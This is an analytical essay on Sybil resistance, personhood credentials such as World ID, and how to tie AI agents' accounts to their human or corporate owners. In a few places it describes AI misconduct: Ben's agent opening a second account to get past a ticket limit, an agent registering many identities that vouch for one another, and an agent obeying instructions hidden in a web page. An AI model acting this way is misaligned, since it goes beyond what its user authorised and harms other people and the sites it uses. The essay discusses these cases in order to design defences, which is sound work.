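The method saves the most checks when the result is lopsided. In a close vote, such as 520 for A and 480 for B, the organiser starts by checking 481 of A's voters. If a tenth of them don't respond, A drops to 472 and B takes the lead, so the organiser checks 473 of B's voters. If a tenth of those don't respond either, A is ahead again, and one more confirmed A voter settles the result. The organiser has then contacted about 955 of the 1,000 voters. The method also favours the side whose supporters are more willing to show identification, because it treats genuine voters who don't respond as false names.

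### Cutting off accounts through their links

A site that records who knows whom can look for false names by examining the network of connections. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a case in which Mallory can link her fake accounts to one another and to her own account, but other users reject requests from names they don't recognise. Every path from the fakes to the rest of the network then runs through Mallory's own account, so removing it disconnects the fakes. In graph theory, her account is a *vertex cut* of size one.

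The site starts from some accounts that it knows to be genuine. It refuses any account that would be cut off from all of them if a single other account were removed. Mallory can vote, but her hundred fake accounts can't, because removing her account would cut them off, however they are connected to one another.

If Mallory and Dee work together, they can link the fakes to both of their accounts, so removing any one account no longer isolates the fakes. The site then has to refuse any account that removing two others would cut off. If it expects at most k people to conspire, it does the same with k accounts instead of two. It also has to repeat the check after each round of refusals, because an account that seemed well connected may have relied on fakes that are now gone.

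A larger k excludes more genuine people, since anyone connected to the rest of the network through only k others looks the same as a fake. The site can make up for some of this by verifying the identities behind a few accounts and treating those accounts as trusted. An efficient algorithm finds the smallest set that would clear every account. The method assumes that strangers refuse friend requests from fake accounts. That assumption is weaker now than when Conitzer and Yokoo wrote in 2010, because an AI agent can spend months talking with someone before it sends a request.

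### Selling, renting and coercion

A uniqueness check applies to the person who enrols, but someone else may later use the credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that one-person credentials guarantee uniqueness only to the extent that people can't resell or share them and automated agents can't generate them.

Adler and colleagues report that people already sell photographs of themselves holding up their passports to buyers who need to pass an identity check. They cite an estimate that put the trade in illicit account registration at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. They expect "authentication farms", where people would verify themselves and hand each account to an AI, to appear wherever a site lets one credential open many accounts.

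Manipulators can still buy identities when each person is limited to one, but a manipulator who needs 20 extra votes has to find 20 people and pay what the cheapest holders will accept. If they would each lend a credential for one poll for $5, the 20 votes would cost $100, about as much as with Japanese phone numbers.

Regular re-authentication stops a buyer from using a credential indefinitely, because the original holder has to come back. World ID, the largest scheme of this kind, uses the phone's camera to compare the person with her enrolment record (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). This makes theft much harder and selling somewhat harder, but a paid lender can look into a camera whenever the buyer asks. If a forum bans the account that misused her credential, the lender can't open another there, but this deters her only if she wants to use the forum herself.

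Coercion is harder to address because anyone who learns Ana's secret can compute H(s, forum), H(s, shop) and every other pseudonym she has. Buterin points out that a government could force people to reveal their secrets, that employers could make disclosure a condition of a job, and that the US has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. One remedy is to have the user and the site compute each pseudonym together, so that Ana couldn't prove which account was hers without the site's help. This makes coercion more difficult but requires every site to keep a service running. According to Biometric Update, the version of World ID that its developers presented in April 2026 uses randomness from several parties to keep records unlinkable and lets users replace their keys.

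### Issuers that invent people

An issuer can add invented people to its own list. The list contains only hashes, to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside the issuer can tell an invented person from a real one. Governments can also create false identities. Buterin imagines an intelligence agency printing millions of false passports to swing an online vote in another country. An honest issuer may become less trustworthy after a change of staff or owner, or miss a flaw that lets others enrol invented people.

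Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and several competing issuers. Auditors can compare the number of credentials with the number of enrolments, although an issuer that makes up people can also falsify its enrolment records. With several issuers available, a site can stop accepting credentials from one it distrusts.

The drawback of having several issuers is that one person can get a credential from each, and a site can't tell that the credentials belong to the same person. With five issuers, she could cast at most five votes, four more than she should. To get the 5,000 fakes that could block any change in a vote with 10,000 genuine participants, a manipulator would have to recruit 1,250 people who had each enrolled with all five issuers. The five-vote limit is a strong defence for a regulator's comment page or a large poll, but in a committee of 12, four extra votes from one member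 would be decisive.

### One name per person, or a rising price

Buterin mainly objects to the goal of exactly one identity per person. Many people keep one account under their own name and another for things they don't want their employer or family to read. An average person can easily get about five Google accounts. Buterin argues that if sites asked for a one-per-person credential and allowed one account each, people would have less pseudonymity than they do now, even if the mathematics worked perfectly.

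Letting each person have three or five accounts, as Adler and colleagues suggest a site might, helps preserve pseudonymity but doesn't prevent coercion. If everyone knows that the limit is five, an official can demand all five. Pseudonyms are also easy to expose, since 33 yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and AI tools can gather such facts from word choice and posting times. Buterin therefore wants people to have spare identities and no publicly known maximum.

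A flat price per identity would allow that but would favour large actors. If one voter has ten times another's wealth, she can buy ten times as many votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to her because the outcome affects ten times as much property. Her total gain from voting is a hundred times the other's. Buterin concludes that N identities should cost in proportion to N².

| Identities | Flat price of $1 | Price of N² dollars |
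|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

On this scale, a second or third pseudonym stays affordable, but a large set of Sybils becomes very expensive. He notes that Twitter's flat fee of $8 a month for a verified badge was too low to prevent abuse.

The rising price is hard to charge because whoever collects it has to know that the hundredth identity belongs to the same person as the first 99, which requires the same uniqueness check. A manipulator can also spread purchases among accomplices. If 100 people buy ten identities each, the thousand identities cost $10,000 instead of $1 million.

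Buterin proposes approximating the curve with many kinds of identity. Most people can easily get an email account, then perhaps a phone number and a passport, but each further kind takes more effort. If sites accept several kinds and none dominates, the effort needed to get extra names rises steeply without anybody setting a price. Somebody with damaged eyes can use a passport, and a stateless person can rely on people who know her. According to Ethereum IPTF, Human Passport, a tool for grant programmes, already works similarly, adding up weak signals such as existing web accounts into one score.

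The arrangement fails if one issuer comes close to serving everyone, because a site can then accept only that issuer's credential. A government or company that enrolled the whole world would create the situation Buterin wants to avoid. He would prefer projects such as World ID to provide the first few million trusted members of networks in which people vouch for one another. His argument doesn't resolve the problem of close votes, however, because a rule that lets people have a few names at a low price suits a discussion forum much better than a referendum.

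### World ID in late 2026

World ID is the most ambitious uniqueness check outside government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. *Personhood credentials* endorses no particular scheme, though two of its lead authors worked at OpenAI. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, a scanner called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, confirms that she is human, and converts the images into an iris code to check that she has never enrolled before. World says the Orb then sends the encrypted images to her phone and deletes its own copies.

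The system must still keep something derived from each iris, or it couldn't recognise one it had already scanned. Nusca reports that World encrypts this information so that even the company can't read it, and that its product chief describes everything as open source and auditable. Publishing the designs helps, but an outsider still has to trust that the Orb in front of her matches them.

Enrolment has slowed. The figures come from Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* and Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. Those in the last two rows come from announcements by Eightco, an investor in the project (Eightco 2025, 2026).

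| Date | People verified by an Orb |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million |
| July 2026 | more than 18 million |

World added roughly 750,000 people a month in the first nine months of 2025, but a little over 100,000 a month afterwards. By November 2025 it had reached less than 2% of its goal of a billion people, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). It had about 1.1 million users in North America in early 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). An American poll that accepted only Orb credentials would therefore exclude more than 99% of adults.

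As on Moltbook, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined World's network, but Orbs had verified fewer than half of them. World's lowest level of verification requires a selfie, the middle level a government document, and only the highest an Orb. The identity app that World opened in more than 150 countries in October 2026 handles all three, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require, so a "verified" badge on one site may mean much less than on another.

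Most of the announced uses don't require each identity to be a different person either. A badge on Zoom calls signals that a participant is human and is who she claims to be. Docusign is testing whether a human is behind a signature, and Tinder whether one is behind a profile. The exception is ticket sales, where World has a tool that lets artists reserve tickets for verified people. If a concert enforced its purchase limit this way, a broker with 1,300 accounts would need 1,300 willing people.

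The business is under strain. Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026. In July, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its own cryptocurrency to investors who can't resell it for a year (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). The buyers included Bain Capital Crypto. Bain Capital was among the financial firms that adopted the checks in October, so its adoption is weaker evidence of demand than adoption by a customer with no stake.

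Regulators in several countries have investigated World or restricted its scanning over privacy and the handling of biometric data. Some governments argued that collecting the data broke local law, and some later lifted their restrictions. World also gives its cryptocurrency to people who enrol. This helps it reach people who have little other use for a credential, but those people have the least to lose by lending it to somebody else.

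## Who answers for an agent's identities

One person can honestly run many AI agents. She might use one for shopping and one for email, and the shopping agent might start ten helpers to compare prices. A rule of one account per person would either forbid this or force all her agents to share a login, so nobody could tell which agent did what. A better rule lets each agent have its own account, tags each account with the person or company behind it, and adds up votes, purchases and ratings by tag.

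### Counting by principal

Nag writes ownership as a function π, where π(i) is the principal who owns identity i. Most mechanisms have access only to i. To count by principal, a site must determine whether π(i) and π(j) are the same, but it doesn't have to identify the principal. A site-specific pseudonym, like those that personhood credentials produce, is enough.

| Mechanism | What one principal's accounts do | Counting accounts | Counting tags |
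|---|---|---|---|
| Forum vote | 50 agents vote yes | 50 votes | 1 vote |
| Ticket sale, limit of six | 10 accounts order six each | 60 tickets | 6 tickets |
| Star rating, four honest ratings averaging 3 | 16 accounts give five stars | average of 4.6 | average of 3.4 |
| VCG auction, Alice bids $100 for a pair | Bob bids $80 for each item from separate accounts | Bob pays $40 | Bob pays $100 |

In the third row, the sixteen ratings become a single five-star rating. If the site can see that the tag belongs to the seller, it can drop that rating too. In the last row, the auctioneer charges Bob for the harm his two accounts do together, so he pays $100 for a pair worth $80 to him and would have done better bidding honestly.

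Agents acting for the same principal may disagree. If 30 of Ana's agents vote yes and 20 vote no, the site can count 0.6 of a vote for yes and 0.4 for no, or ask Ana which ballot to count. Either way, she gets one vote in total.

Tags also help reputation systems. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes a trust system for agents in which an operator's violations stay on its record when its agents register again under new names, which makes whitewashing harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another. A reputation system with access to tags can trace the endorsements to one principal and ignore them.

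### One delegation, step by step

A tag is useful only if the site can trust it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted what it is about to do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let a travel app read your calendar without learning your password.

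Suppose Ana wants an agent to vote for her in a forum's polls and spend up to $20 in its shop.

1. Ana signs in to an identity provider, such as her email company, her employer or an issuer of personhood credentials.
2. She signs a *delegation credential*. It contains the agent's own identifier, the two things it may do, an expiry date and her tag for this forum. Her digital signature lets anyone detect a later change.
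3. The agent shows the credential to the forum, which checks the signature and the date and issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to each request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token with separate fields for the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. An agent that simply logs in as Ana leaves no such record.
4. The agent votes. The forum stores the agent's identifier in its log and adds the vote to Ana's tag.
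5. The agent starts a helper to buy a book and gives it a narrower credential, with the same tag and a $5 limit. If the helper also tries to vote, the forum sees that the tag has already voted.
6. Ana changes her mind and withdraws the credential. From then on the forum should refuse the agent.

The last step fails if the forum checks only once. In an example from the Australian framework, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Some actions also need finer control than a daily or monthly expiry date allows. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that include one tying each grant of authority to a particular action. Another lets an agent shared by several people keep working for Ben if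 Ana withdraws her permission.

The rules also need to cover agents that copy themselves. In *SAGA* (2025), a security design for agents, only users can register an agent, so an agent's copy has to use its parent's identity and keys. An agent that made forty-nine copies of itself would still count as one identity.

### What a tag can't stop

Delegation makes it easier to lend an identity. Someone who rents out an ordinary account may have to appear on camera whenever the site requires it. With a delegation credential, she can sign once and let Mallory's agent vote under her tag until the credential expires. If Mallory pays 20 people to do this, the forum receives 20 valid signatures with 20 different tags. If credentials expire sooner, Mallory has to go back to the lenders more often, but Ana also has to sign more often.

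Shell companies are a legal way to get more tags. Horizon, the bidder that entered a broadband auction as two companies, could have given each one a genuine company credential. If registering a company costs $100, ten tags cost $1,000, which is trivial in an auction for billions. The auctioneer can ask for the owners' tags instead, but then has to decide what counts as ownership. If an investor owns 60% of one bidder and 30% of another, it is unclear whether the bidders should count as one principal or two. US spectrum auctions require bidders to list every owner with a stake of 10% or more, but owners can still hold stakes through relatives and stand-ins.

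Someone who steals an agent's tag can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that agents today typically hold secrets that anyone can copy and that give broad access to whoever has them. Moltbook's exposed login keys were of this kind. The paper proposes keys that never leave a piece of hardware and each work for only one service. A person would sign limits on what the agent may do and approve individual actions from her own device.

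Hardware stops a thief from copying an agent's signing key. However, an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page still signs with its genuine key, so its vote passes every check. Human approval could catch this, but *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

NIST also reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and that companies may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. A manipulator can exploit this by having untagged agents pose as people. Tags therefore protect a count only if the site excludes untagged accounts from it. For example, a forum could let untagged accounts read and post but not vote.

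### Proposals and standards

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for identifying individual AI systems. It would give an ID to each *instance*, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. The ID consists of a unique string and attached information, such as safety certificates, past incidents and the instance that created this one. If a user tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign and it starts a new instance for every target, an investigator could trace the new instances back to the original through their IDs.

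The proposal has to withstand three attacks. Somebody could alter an ID on its way to the site, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a reliable link between the ID and what the instance sends, and for this Chan and colleagues point to existing standards that label the origin of images and text.

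They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps let only public authorities see it, though they warn that anyone who obtains the information can pass it on. They recommend limited experiments in which services might slow down instances without IDs but still let them in.

Later work concentrates on linking agents to their owners. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, describes credentials that bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it and leave a record that leads back to a human. Payment companies have gone furthest in using such links, because someone has to pay for each purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. Google's protocol has the user sign a mandate tied to the contents of the purchase. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, where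 the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made a purchase, according to the Australian framework. These systems establish who pays, but a person with five cards can still look like five customers.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST staff proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the project at first to agents inside organisations, which can control them more closely, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that still calls the project "planned". NIST has begun a series of posts on the subject, and the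 second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October.

The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government also had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

NIST has started with the easier case, in which an employer already knows whose agents are on its network. Auction sites, polls and review sites face the harder case, in which they do not have that knowledge. The Australian framework distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet. It recommends limiting each person to one basic credential and binding each agent to a principal. But no authority can require anyone on the open internet to adopt either control, and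 the framework describes the identity registries and reputation systems there as largely immature.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's identity wallet is the closest thing to a public system that tags could rely on. It is a phone app that holds digital versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences. EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer one, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, and Ozols expected the wallet in the first half of 2027.

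Residents don't have to use the wallet. The regulation behind it requires the largest online platforms to accept it from users who choose it, and generally bars sites from refusing pseudonyms unless a law requires identification. Those pseudonyms help a site count people only if each person always uses the same one there, as with personhood credentials.

Disclosure laws address whether people know they are dealing with a bot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Neither law requires the bot to reveal its owner. Fifty bots with one owner could all truthfully announce that they are bots, and a poll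 that accepted bots without checking who owned them would count all fifty. Chan and colleagues note that under the European rule, people may learn that they are talking to an AI without learning which one.

Identity rules for phones and companies vary by country. More than 150 countries require people to register with identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card, but the United States and Britain don't, which helps to explain why it is so cheap to verify accounts with American and British numbers. Britain began requiring company directors and controlling owners to verify their identity in November 2025. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners. If a site accepts companies and phone numbers from any country, someone creating false identities can therefore use the laxest company registry and the cheapest numbers.

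### What a system of proof would have to settle

A government can issue identity credentials and check people against its own records, but some people will not want to criticise their government using a credential it issued. Private issuers avoid that problem, but they may invent people or go out of business. Companies need an issuer of their own, most naturally the registry that records them. Somebody also has to link each company's tag to its owners' tags, or an owner can vote once as herself and once through each of her firms.

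Asking users to prove they are different people takes a site almost no effort, so sites will ask more often than they need to unless a rule stops them. A shop that gives each new customer a $5 voucher has a reason to check that its customers are all different people, but a shop that just sells socks does not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should lead to information about the user and what recipients may do with the ID. A site that can contact an agent through its ID can also send it malicious instructions.

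**Appeals.** Some honest people will fail a check, and an appeal that takes a month won't help them if the vote closes tomorrow. American elections handle this with provisional ballots. When a voter's eligibility is in doubt, officials set her ballot aside and count it only if she turns out to be eligible. An online vote could do the same, and organizers often wouldn't need to resolve the disputes. If yes leads by 200 votes and only 150 ballots are set aside, those ballots can't change the result.

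*Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists owners denying responsibility for what their agents did as a threat. But some owners may not have expected what their agent did. Suppose Ben tells an agent to get him ten concert tickets, and it opens a second account to get around the six-ticket limit. He didn't ask for that, but he has four tickets that other fans should have had. A sensible rule would take back the extra tickets whatever Ben intended, and fine only people who knew or ignored a warning.

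Taking back the gains isn't enough to deter a deliberate manipulator. As with audits of agents' reports, the penalty has to grow as the chance of being caught shrinks. A site that catches one manipulator in five would need to take back the gain and add a fine of at least four times that amount. Ben's case also suggests a role for the agent's developer, who may see thousands of such incidents where Ben sees one, and who can change how the agent behaves. Making developers share the liability would give them a reason to make that change, although the rule would be hard to apply to free software that a user has modified.

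Victims of theft need different treatment. If Ana is fully liable for whatever a thief does with her agent, she'll guard its keys carefully, but one mistake could ruin her. American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, which leaves banks with most of the loss and a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar cap for stolen agents would move the cost to the companies that issue credentials.

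In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A rule that made people identify themselves before posting would face the same objection, but one that required identification only for a post to be counted might not. US agencies, for example, are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments, not count votes, so a regulator could accept anonymous comments, ignore their number and lose little. The millions of fake net neutrality comments mattered mainly because people cited the totals as a measure of public opinion.

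### Should proof be mandatory?

The argument for mandatory tags is that manipulators would opt out of a voluntary scheme, so it would mostly label honest users, who have little reason to refuse a tag. A site could count only tagged accounts, but it may lose users to rivals that accept everybody. A law would put all sites in the same position. It would also give people harmed by an agent somebody to sue, which becomes more important as agents buy, sell and sign contracts.

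From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site in 2009 rather than comply. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012, partly because there was no sign that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts and because users had moved to foreign sites.

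The Korean rule tied real identities to speech and left each site holding the records. Tags that worked as designed would do neither, so the rule's failure doesn't rule them out. It does show how easily users can leave a national scheme and how much damage stored identity records can do. A government could also start with anonymous tags and later order issuers to record who holds each one. Cryptography can keep issuers from linking old tags to people, but a legislature could still require a new kind that can be linked.

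Compulsory identification would also shut out some people without official documents, and it would do little against lent credentials, since the lender has complied with the law. These drawbacks are easier to justify where a head count is used to distribute public money or to make decisions that bind people who disagree with them. For product reviews or forum discussions, a site can usually rely on purchase requirements, deposits or initial limits on newcomers, without requiring anyone to prove who they are.

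### AI systems as principals

Tags depend on every agent having a person or company responsible for it. But some AI systems might one day have interests of their own that deserve weight. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Even if each copy's claim to resources and influence were no stronger than one person's, the copies together would soon have most of the claims. Ignoring those claims could wrong an enormous number of beings, but honouring them in the simplest way could be disastrous for humans.

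Suppose a town with 10,000 human voters gives a vote to one AI system, and the number of copies doubles every hour. After 14 hours there are 16,384, enough to outvote all the humans. If a copy costs a dollar to run on the day of the vote, a majority costs $10,001. If each copy really is a separate being with its own interests, none of them is a Sybil, and a perfect uniqueness check would admit them all. A false-name-proof rule wouldn't help either, because the definition of false-name-proofness takes the set of principals as given, and here one voter can create more.

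*Toward Web 4.0* suggests three possible foundations for a kind of uniqueness suited to AI agents: a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. A fingerprint would give all copies of a model a single shared vote, even if their histories had diverged widely. An operator's statement depends on the honesty of the party that gains most from a high number of identities. A deposit would let an operator with more money hold more identities.

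Exact copies of an agent want the same things, but that alone doesn't make them one voter, just as agreement doesn't make Ana and Ben one principal. Two copies on separate machines may also gain or lose separately, since somebody could shut one down and leave the other running.

Copies could share a vote instead. If one system has one vote and makes 16,383 copies of itself, each of the 16,384 gets 1/16,384 of a vote, so copying gains nothing, as with any proportional rule. But after ten years, the copies may be as different from one another as siblings. They would still each have a tiny fraction of a vote because they began as copies, whereas human children don't divide their parents' vote.

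Human children wait about 18 years to vote, and a society could make copies wait too. At a dollar a day, running one copy for 18 years costs $6,570, so running enough copies for a majority in the town would cost about $66 million. That would protect a town council, but perhaps not a national government. Licensing the creation of new voters would work at any scale, but it would let existing voters decide which minds may exist or take part, and they would have an interest in keeping the number low.

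Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that divides resources without regard to population size. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, the digital minds would have almost as much as if they had everything, and the human share could still make every human rich if the economy had grown enormously. Political power is harder to divide this way because a majority can vote to change the shares. The human share would need a protection that no majority could repeal, enforced by someone stronger than the majority.

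Others object that no accepted test shows that any AI system has interests that matter morally, and that until one does, a society can assign every AI vote to the person or company that runs the system. The reply is that people may keep denying such interests after the evidence changes, because admitting them would mean losing power. A company that ran a million AI systems with votes would instead want everyone to believe that the systems have moral standing.

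The firm could train a system to care sincerely about whatever suits the firm, instead of finding one that already agrees. Each copy would then vote honestly, under its own name and for what it saw as its own interests.
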